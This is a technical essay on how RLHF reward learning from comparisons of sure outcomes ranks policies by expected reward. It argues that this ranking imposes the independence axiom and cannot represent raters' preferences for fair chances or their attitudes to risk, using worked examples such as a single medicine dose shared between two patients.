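# Learned rewards, the independence axiom and fair chances in preference-trained AI

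## From rater comparisons to a policy, and the independence axiom

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's preferences. Developers use it when they can recognize good behavior, such as a clear explanation, a kind tone or a backflip by a simulated robot, but can't write a formula for it. People called raters look at two finished results and pick the better one. The developers fit a numerical score, called the learned reward, to those picks and then adjust the AI system until its results score highly on average.

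The difficulty lies in the averaging. An AI system's actions and their results depend partly on chance, so training needs a way to rank spreads of possible results. RLHF ranks them by their mean score. Ranking by a mean is also the core of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, and preferences that fit that theory must satisfy the independence axiom. Nobody asks raters about chances, and so not about the axiom either. Some raters may well reject it, because on a common view of fairness, two people with equal claims to one indivisible good should each get a fair chance of it, and that view is hard to reconcile with independence.

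### What raters compare

Current practice follows the pattern set by experiments on video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of the AI system's behavior. Contractors could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or decline to compare them. They took three to five seconds on average to answer, and each experiment took between half an hour and five hours of human time.

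With language models, the two clips become two written responses to the same prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give an example from a public dataset. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The rater prefers the second answer. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the response the rater chose and $y_l$ for the one the rater passed over. The training data are then $n$ such triples:

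$$\mathcal{D} = \{(x_i,\, y_{w,i},\, y_{l,i})\}_{i=1}^{n}.$$

Raters compare sure outcomes, such as a clip that has already run or text that is already on the screen. They don't choose between one answer for certain and a 50% chance of another.

Some interfaces record how strongly a rater prefers a response as well as which one they prefer. Early work on Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. But the developers reduced those answers to chosen and rejected before training a reward on them, as Lambert (2026) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

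### From choices to a learned reward

Raters disagree with each other, and with themselves on different days, so developers need a statistical model of their answers. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns every response a score $r(x,y)$ and makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between two scores:

$$\Pr(\text{the rater picks } y_w \text{ over } y_l) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

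When two responses have equal scores, the rater has a 50% chance of picking each. If one response leads by one point, the rater has about a 73% chance of picking it, and a two-point lead raises that to about 88%. In chess ratings, too, a gap in points corresponds to a probability of winning.

Fitting the reward means searching for the scores that would have made the raters' actual choices most probable:

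$$\hat r = \arg\max_{r}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

If three raters in four prefer one response to another, and no other data bear on the pair, the best-fitting gap in reward is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. In practice $r$ is a large neural network, typically a language model whose output layer has been replaced with one that produces a single number, so it can also score responses that no rater has seen. The fit depends only on the gaps between scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change the predicted choices. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled their rewards to have a mean of zero and a constant spread.

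The probability in the Bradley–Terry formula describes noise in the rater's answer, not uncertainty about what the rater will get. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) distinguishes the two, since a model of choice between gambles has to handle both the randomness of the outcome and the error in the response. RLHF data ordinarily contain only the error. How much the fitted gaps can reveal about attitudes to risk is a separate question.

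### From a learned reward to a policy

A policy is the rule by which the AI system picks its words or actions. For a language model it is a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses, given the prompt. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise its expected reward,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big],$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts. In words: draw a prompt, let the policy draw a response, look up the learned reward, and average over many repetitions.

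Pushing hard on this formula tends to go badly. The learned reward is only a stand-in for what raters want, and a policy that wanders far from ordinary text may find responses that score well and read terribly. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for departing from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, often the model as it stood before this stage:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = J(\pi) - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big],$$

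$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence on the second line measures how much more likely the policy makes each of its own responses than the reference policy does, averaged over those responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes differences between them.

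This objective has a known best answer. Lambert derives it in a few lines:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\hat r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. So the best policy starts from the reference policy's odds and tilts them. If one response outscores another by $d$ points, its odds against that other response go up by a factor of $e^{d/\beta}$. Unless $\beta$ is tiny, the result is still a random policy.

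By 2026, preference training is one of several stages, and leading models go through many rounds of training. A large share of the reinforcement learning now uses rewards from automatic checks, such as whether a math answer is right. Preference rewards are still used alongside these. For example, the published recipe for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 ends with a stage that combines such checks with reward models for general preferences. Some developers also replace many of the human raters with AI judges. Despite these changes, the objective in the preference stage is still a mean of scores fitted to comparisons of sure outcomes.

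### Lotteries and the four axioms

Decision theorists have a precise account of when it makes sense to rank risky options by a mean. They model these options as lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Stefánsson stresses in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that "lottery" is a technical term for any option with several possible outcomes and known probabilities, whether or not anyone is gambling. A sure outcome counts as a trivial lottery, in which one outcome has probability 1.

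Take three lotteries $P$, $Q$ and $R$. Write $P \succsim Q$ when a person likes $P$ at least as much as $Q$, $P \succ Q$ when the preference is strict, and $P \sim Q$ when the person is indifferent. The mixture $pP + (1-p)R$ gives $P$ with probability $p$ and $R$ otherwise. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built their theory of utility in the 1940s on conditions that textbooks now usually state as four axioms:

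- Completeness: for any two lotteries, $P \succsim Q$ or $Q \succsim P$, or both.
- Transitivity: if $P \succsim Q$ and $Q \succsim R$, then $P \succsim R$.
- Continuity: if $P \succsim Q \succsim R$, then some probability $p$ makes the person indifferent between $Q$ and the mixture $pP + (1-p)R$.
- Independence: $P \succsim Q$ if and only if $pP + (1-p)R \succsim pQ + (1-p)R$, for every lottery $R$ and every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1.

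*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates independence with fruit. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana and is offered a choice of two coins with the same weighting. Heads wins the apple on one coin and the banana on the other, while tails on either wins chocolate. Under independence, the person must prefer the apple coin however the coins are weighted, because the chocolate is common to both options.

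People break the independence axiom fairly reliably, even though it sounds hard to resist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry describes the best-known case, which the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s. One of a hundred tickets will be drawn. Option one pays \$2,400 on every ticket. Option two pays \$2,500 on 33 tickets, \$2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Many people take the certain \$2,400. If the \$2,400 is then removed from the same 66 tickets in both options, option one pays \$2,400 on 34 tickets and option two pays \$2,500 on 33. Many of the same people now choose option two. Independence forbids this switch because both options changed in the same way. People seem to switch because a prize on one ticket changes how it feels to lose on another.

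A further background assumption is that a person who satisfies these axioms considers only the final probabilities, however many stages of chance produced them. Stefánsson lists this separately, as the reduction of compound lotteries, and notes the complaint that it leaves no room for liking or disliking gambling as such.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem ties the axioms to averages. A person's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function $u$ on outcomes such that

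$$P \succsim Q \iff \sum_{o} P(o)\,u(o) \;\geq\; \sum_{o} Q(o)\,u(o).$$

The function is unique except for its zero point and unit. The converse of the theorem also holds, so anyone who ranks lotteries by the mean of some fixed score satisfies independence.

We measure $u$ by asking about lotteries. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy example, a traveler likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We set Amsterdam's utility to 0 and Cardiff's to 1. If the traveler is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok's utility is 3/4. The ranking of the three cities alone would not determine that number.

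Expected learned reward has the same form as the sum in the theorem, with $\hat r$ in place of $u$, but $u$ comes from choices among lotteries and $\hat r$ from choices among sure outcomes. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert says RLHF "leans on" the theorem to justify a single numerical reward, then argues that almost none of the theorem's conditions hold. Raters' preferences drift, depend on framing, can be circular, and have many dimensions that a single number collapses into one. These problems are serious, but none is specifically about chance. A rater could have stable, consistent preferences over sure outcomes and still reject independence.

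### Where chance comes in after training

If AI systems behaved deterministically in a predictable world, all this would matter little, since every policy would amount to a sure outcome. They don't. The standard formula for the probability of a trajectory $\tau$, the full record of one run, has a factor for each source of chance:

$$p_\pi(\tau) = \underbrace{\rho(s_0)}_{\text{starting point}} \times \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \Big[\, \underbrace{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}_{\text{policy's choice}} \times \underbrace{p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t, a_t)}_{\text{environment's response}} \,\Big].$$

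$s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, and $a_t$ is the action the system takes in it. The factor $\rho(s_0)$ describes the random draw of the starting situation, which for a chatbot reflects the variety of prompts people send. The factor $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ describes the policy's sampling, so the same prompt sent twice can get two different answers. The factor $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ describes the environment's response, such as a user's next message, a web search result or a pedestrian stepping into a robot's path. Choosing a policy therefore means choosing a lottery over trajectories. Bowling and colleagues make this explicit by treating a preference between two policies as a preference between the distributions of histories they produce.

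The usual setup for chatbots leaves out the last factor. It treats one prompt and one response as a complete episode and ignores whatever the user does afterwards. This is a simplification, because the same medical advice can send one reader to a doctor and another back to bed. It is harder to defend for agents that take dozens of steps in a live environment. The same gap is plainer in robotics. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) contrasts the fixed trajectories that raters usually see with the spread of outcomes a robot produces when it navigates among people.

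Suppose one policy always answers the same half of prompts well and the other half badly, while another policy has a 50% chance of answering any given prompt well. Averaged over prompts, the two can have the same expected reward, but only the second gives users whose prompts fall in the bad half a chance of a good answer.

### One dose, two patients

For example, suppose an AI system allocates a clinic's only dose of a medicine between two patients, Ana and Ben, who need it equally and would benefit equally. The system's raters have compared only two outcomes, "Ana gets it" ($A$) and "Ben gets it" ($B$). Neither description includes how the system reached its decision.

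Since the patients' claims are equal, suppose the raters are indifferent and their answers split evenly. The best-fitting gap is then zero, so $\hat r(A) = \hat r(B)$. Let $q$ be the probability that a policy gives the dose to Ana. Its expected reward is

$$q\,\hat r(A) + (1-q)\,\hat r(B),$$

which comes to the same number whatever $q$ is. Always choosing Ana, always choosing Ben and tossing a fair coin all tie.

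Many people would not call it a tie. They have a fair-chance preference: they don't mind which patient gets the dose, but they strictly prefer a lottery between the two to handing it outright to either. In symbols,

$$\tfrac12 A + \tfrac12 B \;\succ\; A \;\sim\; B.$$

This pattern violates independence, and the economist Peter Diamond made it the center of his objection to applying the axiom to social choices. A rater with these preferences had no way to report them, because both outcomes on offer were certain and "no preference" was an honest answer.

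Ana's even chance could come from any of the three sources. The policy might sample its answer with equal odds. The system might use an outside device, such as a random number generator at the clinic. Or the system might always favor the patient whose name comes first on the form, while the clinic's staff shuffle the names.

### The question, in three versions

Suppose raters have compared only sure outcomes, and the learned reward fits all of those comparisons. What conditions must the raters' preferences over lotteries satisfy for expected learned reward to rank policies as they would? Where does this ranking differ from theirs if they care about fair chances?

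If the question is about the training objective, it can be answered mathematically, without an experiment. One can calculate the scores of two policies, such as "always Ana" and the coin toss, and compare the result with the raters' own ranking. It matters whether the score includes the KL penalty.

When several policies tie for the top score, the ranking alone doesn't determine which of them training will reach. The KL penalty can break the tie, but it favors the policy whose odds are closest to the reference policy's. An optimal policy might therefore split its choices evenly between Ana and Ben just because the reference policy did, without any rater's view of fairness playing a part.

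What a trained model does is an empirical question. Training stops short of the optimum, the reward network makes mistakes on cases it hasn't seen, and later stages of training can overwrite earlier ones. The model may also respond to details that shouldn't matter, like the order of the two names. Deployment settings also affect the outcome. If developers set a model to always produce its most probable next word, it will give the same answer to the same form every time, even if it learned nearly even odds.

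## What comparisons of sure outcomes reveal about risk

Developers have good reasons not to ask raters about lotteries. Many people handle probabilities badly, and the Allais choices show that answers about gambles can violate the independence axiom. If an AI system runs for a long time, raters may not even understand the question. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) argue that a person cannot take in an endless trajectory, let alone a probability distribution over such trajectories. They propose that people compare short stretches of behavior instead.

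A developer who asks raters only about sure outcomes still has to deal with risk, because every policy is a lottery and the training objective has to rank policies against each other. If raters give no information about which gambles they would accept, that information has to come from an assumption in the statistical model of their answers.

### Three scales for the same outcomes

The least informative scale is a ranking. It shows only the order in which a person prefers outcomes, so any numbers in that order can represent it. If 1, 2 and 3 represent someone's ranking of three answers, so do 1, 2 and 3,000.

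A strength-of-preference scale also orders the gaps between outcomes. Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, call such a scale a measurable value function and write it $v$. Its defining property is that moving from $x$ to $w$ is a bigger improvement than moving from $z$ to $y$ exactly when

$$v(w) - v(x) \;>\; v(y) - v(z).$$

This definition does not involve chance. Differences in von Neumann–Morgenstern utility $u$ are also meaningful, but they describe which gambles a person would accept. The two scales are easy to confuse because both are unique except for their zero point and unit.

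Dyer and Sarin use an example with oranges to separate dislike of risk from strength of preference. Someone is indifferent between three oranges for certain and a 50% chance of eight oranges (otherwise none). Economists would normally call this person risk-averse, since the gamble pays four oranges on average. But suppose the person also says that going from none to three is as big an improvement as going from three to eight. Then three oranges are halfway between none and eight on the person's strength-of-preference scale, $v$, and averaging $v$ fully explains the choice. The person doesn't dislike risk as such, but cares less about each extra orange. Dyer and Sarin call such a person relatively risk neutral.

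A second person might make the same choice but value every orange equally. The halfway point on this person's scale is four oranges, yet they would accept three in place of the gamble. Dyer and Sarin call this one-orange difference a relative risk premium, and it measures a dislike of risk itself. Both people would choose eight oranges over three.

Theorists have long disputed whether $u$ and $v$ ought to coincide. Moscati and Zappia (2024), in *Between Worlds*, credit Daniel Ellsberg with first clarifying, in 1954, the peculiar sense in which von Neumann and Morgenstern used the word "utility". According to Dyer and Sarin, Ellsberg and Peter Fishburn both refused to infer strength of preference from choices between lotteries, because the axioms for strength of preference don't involve risk. The economist John Harsanyi argued instead that people's choices between lotteries should depend only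 on how strongly they feel about the outcomes.

In *Strength of Preference and Risky Choice*, Sarin worked out when the two scales can be treated as one. If two options have different results when it rains and the same result when it doesn't, the person's sense of how far apart the rainy-day results are must not depend on the dry-day result. This condition looks a lot like the independence axiom, applied to strengths of preference instead of choices. But as Dyer and Sarin point out, the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't imply it, so a person can satisfy them all and still have a $u$ that differs from $v$.

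Dietrich (2022), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, questions economists' habit of using $u$ to measure how well off people are and proposes a different measure. *On The Independence Axiom*, an online essay, goes further and claims that people's subjective values and their utilities for gambles don't match in practice. Experimental results are more mixed, and some of the apparent mismatch may come from how people distort probabilities.

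### How inconsistent answers reveal gaps

One would expect RLHF comparisons to yield only a ranking. The learned reward nevertheless has definite gaps, and these come from the raters' inconsistency.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how far different kinds of data would pin down a reward function if developers had an unlimited supply. They score a trajectory $\tau$ by its return $G(\tau)$, which is its total reward with later steps discounted. A noiseless rater always picks the trajectory with the higher return. A rater with Boltzmann noise, which is the Bradley–Terry model applied to returns, picks $\tau_2$ over $\tau_1$ with probability

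$$\sigma\big(b\,[G(\tau_2) - G(\tau_1)]\big),$$

where the positive number $b$ sets how reliable the rater is.

If the noise parameter $b$ is known, comparisons of complete trajectories with Boltzmann noise determine every difference in return (Theorem 3.9). Preferences over lotteries, which Skalse and colleagues model as choices of the higher expected return, determine the same differences up to a common multiplier (Theorem 3.12). Noiseless comparisons of trajectories generally determine less, because they show only which return is larger. A noisy rater can therefore reveal more than a perfectly consistent one, who picks $y$ over $x$ every time whether the gap is large or small.

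Even noiseless comparisons can reveal how much more one step is worth than another if raters compare fragments of different lengths and the return is just a sum over steps. For example, a rater who thinks two steps of one kind exactly balance one step of another reveals that the second kind is worth twice the first. By Theorem 3.10, noiseless comparisons of fragments fix the reward up to a multiplier in some environments, but in others they fix little more than the order of the rewards and which of them are zero. A chatbot rater who compares two whole responses has no such steps to add up.

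Skalse and colleagues warn that the Boltzmann results "rely very heavily on the precise structure of the decision noise". If a rater errs on one comparison in ten, whether the pair is close or lopsided, they choose the option they prefer 90% of the time for every pair. Their choice rates then can't be used to infer how strongly they prefer it. The results also assume that raters see each pair many times.

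If the same function $G$ determines both the noise in raters' comparisons and their preferences over lotteries, the two theorems together imply that noisy comparisons reveal everything that preferences over lotteries would, so questions about lotteries would be unnecessary. Skalse and colleagues assume such a shared scale, and their mathematics does not establish whether real raters have one.

### Same answers, different gambles

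Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a medicine. Answer $x$ is useless, $y$ is sound but general, and $z$ is sound and fits the user's case. Raters choose $y$ over $x$ 88% of the time and $z$ over $y$ 73% of the time. Setting the reward of $x$ to zero, the Bradley–Terry fit is

$$\hat r(x) = 0, \qquad \hat r(y) = \ln\frac{0.88}{0.12} \approx 2, \qquad \hat r(z) \approx 2 + \ln\frac{0.73}{0.27} \approx 3.$$

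Suppose one policy always gives $y$, and another gives $z$ with probability $p$ and $x$ otherwise. Their expected rewards are equal when $3p = 2$, or $p = 2/3$.

Suppose two raters, Carla and Dev, both produce exactly these choice rates. Carla would accept the gamble at any chance of $z$ above 2/3. Dev thinks a useless answer about medicine is a serious failure and wants at least a 0.9 chance of $z$ before giving up the certainty of $y$. If we set the utility of $x$ to 0 and of $z$ to 1, the utility of $y$ is 2/3 for Carla and 0.9 for Dev, but their comparisons don't show this difference.

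A policy with an 80% chance of $z$ has an expected reward of 2.4, so the objective ranks it above always giving $y$. Carla shares that ranking, but Dev doesn't. They disagree in the same way at every chance of $z$ between 2/3 and 0.9.

More comparisons of sure outcomes would provide no evidence about gambles. For example, the model predicts that raters will pick $z$ over $x$ about 95% of the time. If they do, this confirms only that the logistic curve fits their answers. Changing the curve also makes little difference. If the noise follows a normal distribution instead, the same choice rates give a break-even chance of about 0.66 rather than 0.67, still far below Dev's 0.9.

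Some comparisons of policies follow from the ranking alone. An 80% chance of $z$ and a 20% chance of $y$ is better for both Carla and Dev than a 60% chance of $z$ and a 40% chance of $y$, because the first policy moves probability from a worse answer to a better one. The ranking alone is not enough when one policy has a higher chance of both the best outcome and the worst.

Dev breaks none of the four axioms, so this problem would remain even if every rater accepted independence. If the learned reward does measure strength of preference, Dev is relatively risk-averse in Dyer and Sarin's sense. One utility function that fits Dev's choices, before rescaling, is

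$$u = 1 - e^{-k\hat r}, \qquad k \approx 0.93.$$

Dyer and Sarin report an argument by David Bell and Howard Raiffa that a rational person's relative risk aversion should be constant, meaning that a single number $k$ in this form covers every outcome. If that were right, the answer to one well-chosen lottery question could be enough to convert a whole strength-of-preference scale into a utility scale. This would work for a learned reward only if the reward measured strength of preference.

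### What a choice rate measures

Comparisons of sure outcomes plausibly reveal something about how strongly people prefer one outcome to another, because people waver more when the options are close. *ResponseRank* (2025) treats the success of RLHF as a sign that training picks up some of this information.

The choice rate measures how easily raters can tell which response is better, which may not reflect how much better it is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, describe two comparisons that raters would almost always answer the same way. In one, the responses differ only by an obvious spelling mistake, and in the other, one response gives accurate health information while the other gives dangerous medical advice. If the choice rate is 99% in both cases, the fitted reward gap is about 4.6 points in both. A policy's expected reward then falls as much from misspelling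 a word in one response out of 100 as from giving dangerous advice in one out of 100.

The inference is even harder with real datasets. Whitfill and Slocum note that these typically contain only one comparison of each pair, which isn't enough to measure a choice rate. The reward network has to estimate the gap from similar pairs, so the size of the gap depends partly on how the network generalizes.

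Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no training method can always find the best policy from noiseless comparisons. Suppose two policies differ on only two prompts, and each is better on one of them. One developer cares mainly about the first prompt and another mainly about the second. They agree about which response is better on each prompt, so their comparisons are identical, and any method must recommend the same policy to both. That policy is wrong for one of them. This argument, too, works for people who satisfy independence.

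One proposed remedy is to ask raters how much they would pay for the better response. Five raters did this for over 25,000 pairs and estimated that it took only about 6–10% more time per answer. In one experiment, raters also compared pairs of whole policies that differed on three prompts. Training on the payment figures favored the policy the raters preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a policy on plain comparisons without a separate reward model. This is decent evidence that ordinary comparisons don't fully capture how strong people's preferences are.

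The Bradley–Terry model describes how answers to a single pair vary, and it doesn't restrict how large the gaps are from one pair to the next. This makes another of Whitfill and Slocum's checks less convincing. They argue that the model must be wrong because the payment figures, pooled over all pairs, don't follow a logistic distribution.

Even if we knew exactly what raters would pay for each improvement, we wouldn't know how they feel about gambles. The proof that Whitfill and Slocum's method finds the best policy assumes that preferences satisfy independence and that utility is linear in money. Together, these assumptions make a rater risk-neutral about money. Dev might pay \$2 to move from $x$ to $y$ and \$3 to move from $x$ to $z$. Those payments would imply a break-even chance of 2/3, but he might still insist on 0.9. Dyer and Sarin had raised a related worry decades earlier, that payments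 measure strength of preference only if the value of an improvement doesn't depend on how much money the person has.

### When raters disagree

So far each choice rate has described one person or a group of identical people, but in practice developers pool answers from many raters. Suppose that out of 100 raters, 88 always choose $y$ over $x$ and 12 always choose $x$. The fitted gap is about 2 points, as before, because it is the natural logarithm of 88/12. But no individual rater's answers show how strongly they prefer one outcome to the other.

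Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, show how badly a headcount can mislead. Their example has two types of rater and two options, one of which has a utility of 0 for everyone. Suppose 70% of raters mildly like the other option, with a utility of 1, and 30% hate it, with a utility of −10. Its average utility is

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-10) = -2.3.$$

Raters who like the option choose it only 73% of the time, because their choices are noisy, and raters who hate it almost never choose it. Overall, raters choose it about 51% of the time, so its fitted reward is slightly above zero and it ranks first under the objective. The reward would hardly change if the option's utility for the raters who hate it fell to −1,000.

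The same thing happens in a more general model, where each rater's utility is a weighted sum of features and the differences in features between responses follow a normal distribution. The fitted reward is then proportional to a weighted average of the raters' utilities. Each rater's weight is the average variance of their answers, so raters who waver count for far more than raters with very firm views, who count for almost nothing.

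In the example of the clinic with one dose, raters could split evenly between "Ana gets it" and "Ben gets it" because they are all indifferent, or because half care intensely about Ana and half about Ben. The reward gap is zero in both cases, but only the indifferent raters would prefer to give each patient a fair chance.

Aouad and colleagues aim to recover the order of average utilities, and their estimator does so when raters' utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. In a test with 200 simulated people, it cut the rate of disagreement with the true average preference from 12% to 8%. They justify averaging with a theorem of Harsanyi's, which shows that if individuals and society all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and a few further conditions hold, social welfare is a sum of individual utilities. The theorem concerns utilities for lotteries, whereas theirs, as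 they acknowledge in a footnote, are for deterministic outcomes. So even a perfect estimate of the average could combine many people's $v$ scales, when the theorem applies to their $u$ scales.

### From partial trajectories to lotteries

Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under two axioms, comparisons of short clips determine a person's preferences over lotteries. This seems to contradict the discussion so far.

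A short clip usually stops before the task is finished, so a rater has to think about what would happen next. In chess, a clip that ends in a winning position looks good even if nobody has won yet. Marklund and Van Roy therefore score a clip by what they call its bootstrapped return, which adds the rewards along the way to a value $V$ for the state where the clip ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T).$$

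(A rival model scores clips by regret, or how far each action fell short of the best one available.) Their Alignment Theorem then rests on these two axioms:

- Reward representation: there is a reward function $r$ such that the person prefers whichever lottery over endless trajectories has the higher expected total reward, in the limit where later rewards are barely discounted.
- Alignment: the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the lottery over futures that starts with that clip, given some fixed picture of how the future unfolds.

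According to the theorem, some pair $(r, V)$ reproduces all of the person's comparisons of clips, and in any such pair, $r$ also reproduces the person's preferences over lotteries.

This result is useful for its intended purpose of separating people's goals from their beliefs. Marklund and Van Roy give the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A rater who wrongly believes that the grid wraps around may prefer to see the robot walk off the left edge. Fitting $r$ and $V$ together puts the mistake into $V$, so the robot doesn't learn that the left edge is a goal.

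Marklund and Van Roy don't derive attitudes to risk from answers about sure outcomes. The alignment axiom treats a clip as a lottery over everything that might follow. Under the reward-representation axiom, the person already ranks lotteries by an expected total, which guarantees that the rankings satisfy independence. They mention that one could start from more basic axioms of the von Neumann–Morgenstern kind, but choose to assume the representation directly.

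The assumption rules out an ordinary preference. Suppose state $A$ is pleasant and state $B$ is unpleasant. One option alternates between them forever. The other tosses a coin once and then stays in $A$ forever or in $B$ forever. The two have the same average reward per step, whatever $r$ is, so only a small advantage from which state comes first in the alternation can separate them. Someone who prefers alternating to the coin toss, regardless of which state comes first, can't satisfy the axiom. Many people would have this preference, choosing a life of good and bad days over an even chance of constant misery. The theorem can recover lottery preferences from clips because its first axiom treats a share of time and a share of probability as interchangeable.

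### When a ranking is enough

Only the ranking of outcomes matters when the environment has no chance in it and the policy is deterministic. Each policy then leads to one outcome, and the best policy is the one with the top-ranked outcome, so maximizing any reward function that ranks the outcomes correctly will select it. For chatbots, Aouad and colleagues state that two utility functions that rank responses the same way select the same responses if there is no KL penalty and outputs are deterministic.

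The KL penalty changes this. If the reference policy gives the three answers about medicine equal odds and $\beta = 1$, then with learned rewards of 0, 2 and 3, the best policy gives $y$ about 26% of the time and $z$ about 71%. Dev's utilities, rescaled to the same range, are 0, 2.7 and 3, which lead to about 41% and 56%. The answers are in the same order, but the policies are quite different. Changing $\beta$ can't turn one policy into the other, because it rescales all the gaps between rewards by the same factor.

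Random prompts are harmless if the policy can give the top-ranked response to every prompt, because there are then no trade-offs. Real training does involve trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out comparisons during a DPO run and found that the model's loss, a measure of its error, was higher at the end than at the start on 27% of them, even though the overall loss fell. Deciding which prompts to improve at the expense of others requires reward gaps between responses that are comparable across prompts.

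An agent's environment adds randomness that no policy can remove. One action may guarantee $y$, while the only action that can lead to $z$ usually does so but sometimes leads to $x$. Skalse and colleagues therefore single out noiseless comparisons as inadequate for finding optimal policies in random environments.

In the simple case of a world without chance, a rater who satisfies independence loses nothing if the developer considers only deterministic policies, since no mixture of outcomes is better than the best outcome in it. But a rater with a fair-chance preference loses the option of a coin toss between Ana and Ben.

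## Where expected-reward maximization assumes independence

Letting the developer also consider random policies doesn't solve this rater's problem. The coin toss becomes a candidate, but its expected reward is never higher than that of both sure allocations. A few lines of algebra show this for any learned reward, however good the raters' data.

### Why the ranking satisfies independence

Write $P(\tau)$ for the probability that a policy produces trajectory $\tau$. Its expected reward is

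$$J(P) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau)\,\hat r(\tau).$$

Each probability appears once in this sum, multiplied by a fixed number. That makes $J$ linear, so the expected reward of a mixture is the same mixture of the expected rewards:

$$J\big(pP + (1-p)R\big) = p\,J(P) + (1-p)\,J(R).$$

Now mix two lotteries $P$ and $Q$ with the same $R$ in the same proportion. When we subtract one score from the other, the contribution of $R$ cancels:

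$$J\big(pP + (1-p)R\big) - J\big(pQ + (1-p)R\big) = p\,\big[J(P) - J(Q)\big].$$

Since $p$ is positive, both sides have the same sign. So $P$ outranks $Q$ exactly when $P$ mixed with $R$ outranks $Q$ mixed with $R$, which is the independence axiom.

The proof holds whether $\hat r$ comes from raters, an automatic check of a math answer or a table of random numbers. If a developer replaced the learned rewards with Dev's true utilities, the objective would trade useless answers against excellent ones as Dev does, but it would still be linear and so satisfy independence. To avoid independence, the developer has to optimize something other than the mean reward, as risk-sensitive objectives do.

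"Mixing" two policies here means tossing a coin once at the start and following the chosen policy to the end, rather than averaging their action probabilities at every step. Suppose a robot passes two junctions, and one policy always turns left while the other always turns right. A single toss produces left-left half the time and right-right half the time. Averaging the probabilities at each junction produces all four combinations of turns equally often. If the reward is 1 for two matching turns and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is 1 with the single toss and 1/2 with step-by-step averaging. Expected reward is linear only in the first kind of mixing.

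### A mixture can't beat both of its parts

Suppose a developer mixes two policies in proportions $q$ and $1-q$. By linearity,

$$J\big(qP + (1-q)Q\big) = q\,J(P) + (1-q)\,J(Q) \;\leq\; \max\{J(P),\, J(Q)\},$$

because an average of two numbers can't exceed the larger one. The mixture equals the better policy only if the two tie or if it gives the worse one no weight.

So no choice of rewards for $A$ and $B$ could rank the coin toss above both sure allocations, and asking raters more questions about who should get the dose wouldn't change that. This assumes that $A$ and $B$ are the only outcomes. If the record shown to raters included the toss, they could score "Ana gets it after a fair toss" as a separate outcome.

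The axiom has the same consequence when we apply it directly to the raters' preferences. If $A \sim B$, we can mix each side half and half with $B$, and independence then requires $\tfrac12 A + \tfrac12 B \sim B$. Anyone who accepts the axiom and is indifferent between the patients must therefore also be indifferent between tossing a coin and choosing either patient outright.

The toss can at best tie for the highest expected reward, and it will usually score slightly lower than the top option. Suppose 100 raters are all indifferent, the interface has no button for a tie, and each rater picks at random. They split exactly 50–50 only about 8% of the time. If they split 52–48 in Ana's favor, the fitted reward gap is about 0.08, and expected reward ranks "always Ana" above the toss and the toss above "always Ben". Maximizing expected reward then means giving Ana the dose every time, even though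 the raters were indifferent and the gap came from noise in their answers.

### Which preferences a reward can express

The argument so far has gone from rewards to rankings, but we can also ask which rankings some reward could produce. Under Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", every goal amounts to maximizing the expected total of a numerical reward. Bowling and colleagues work out exactly what a person's preferences must be like for this to hold.

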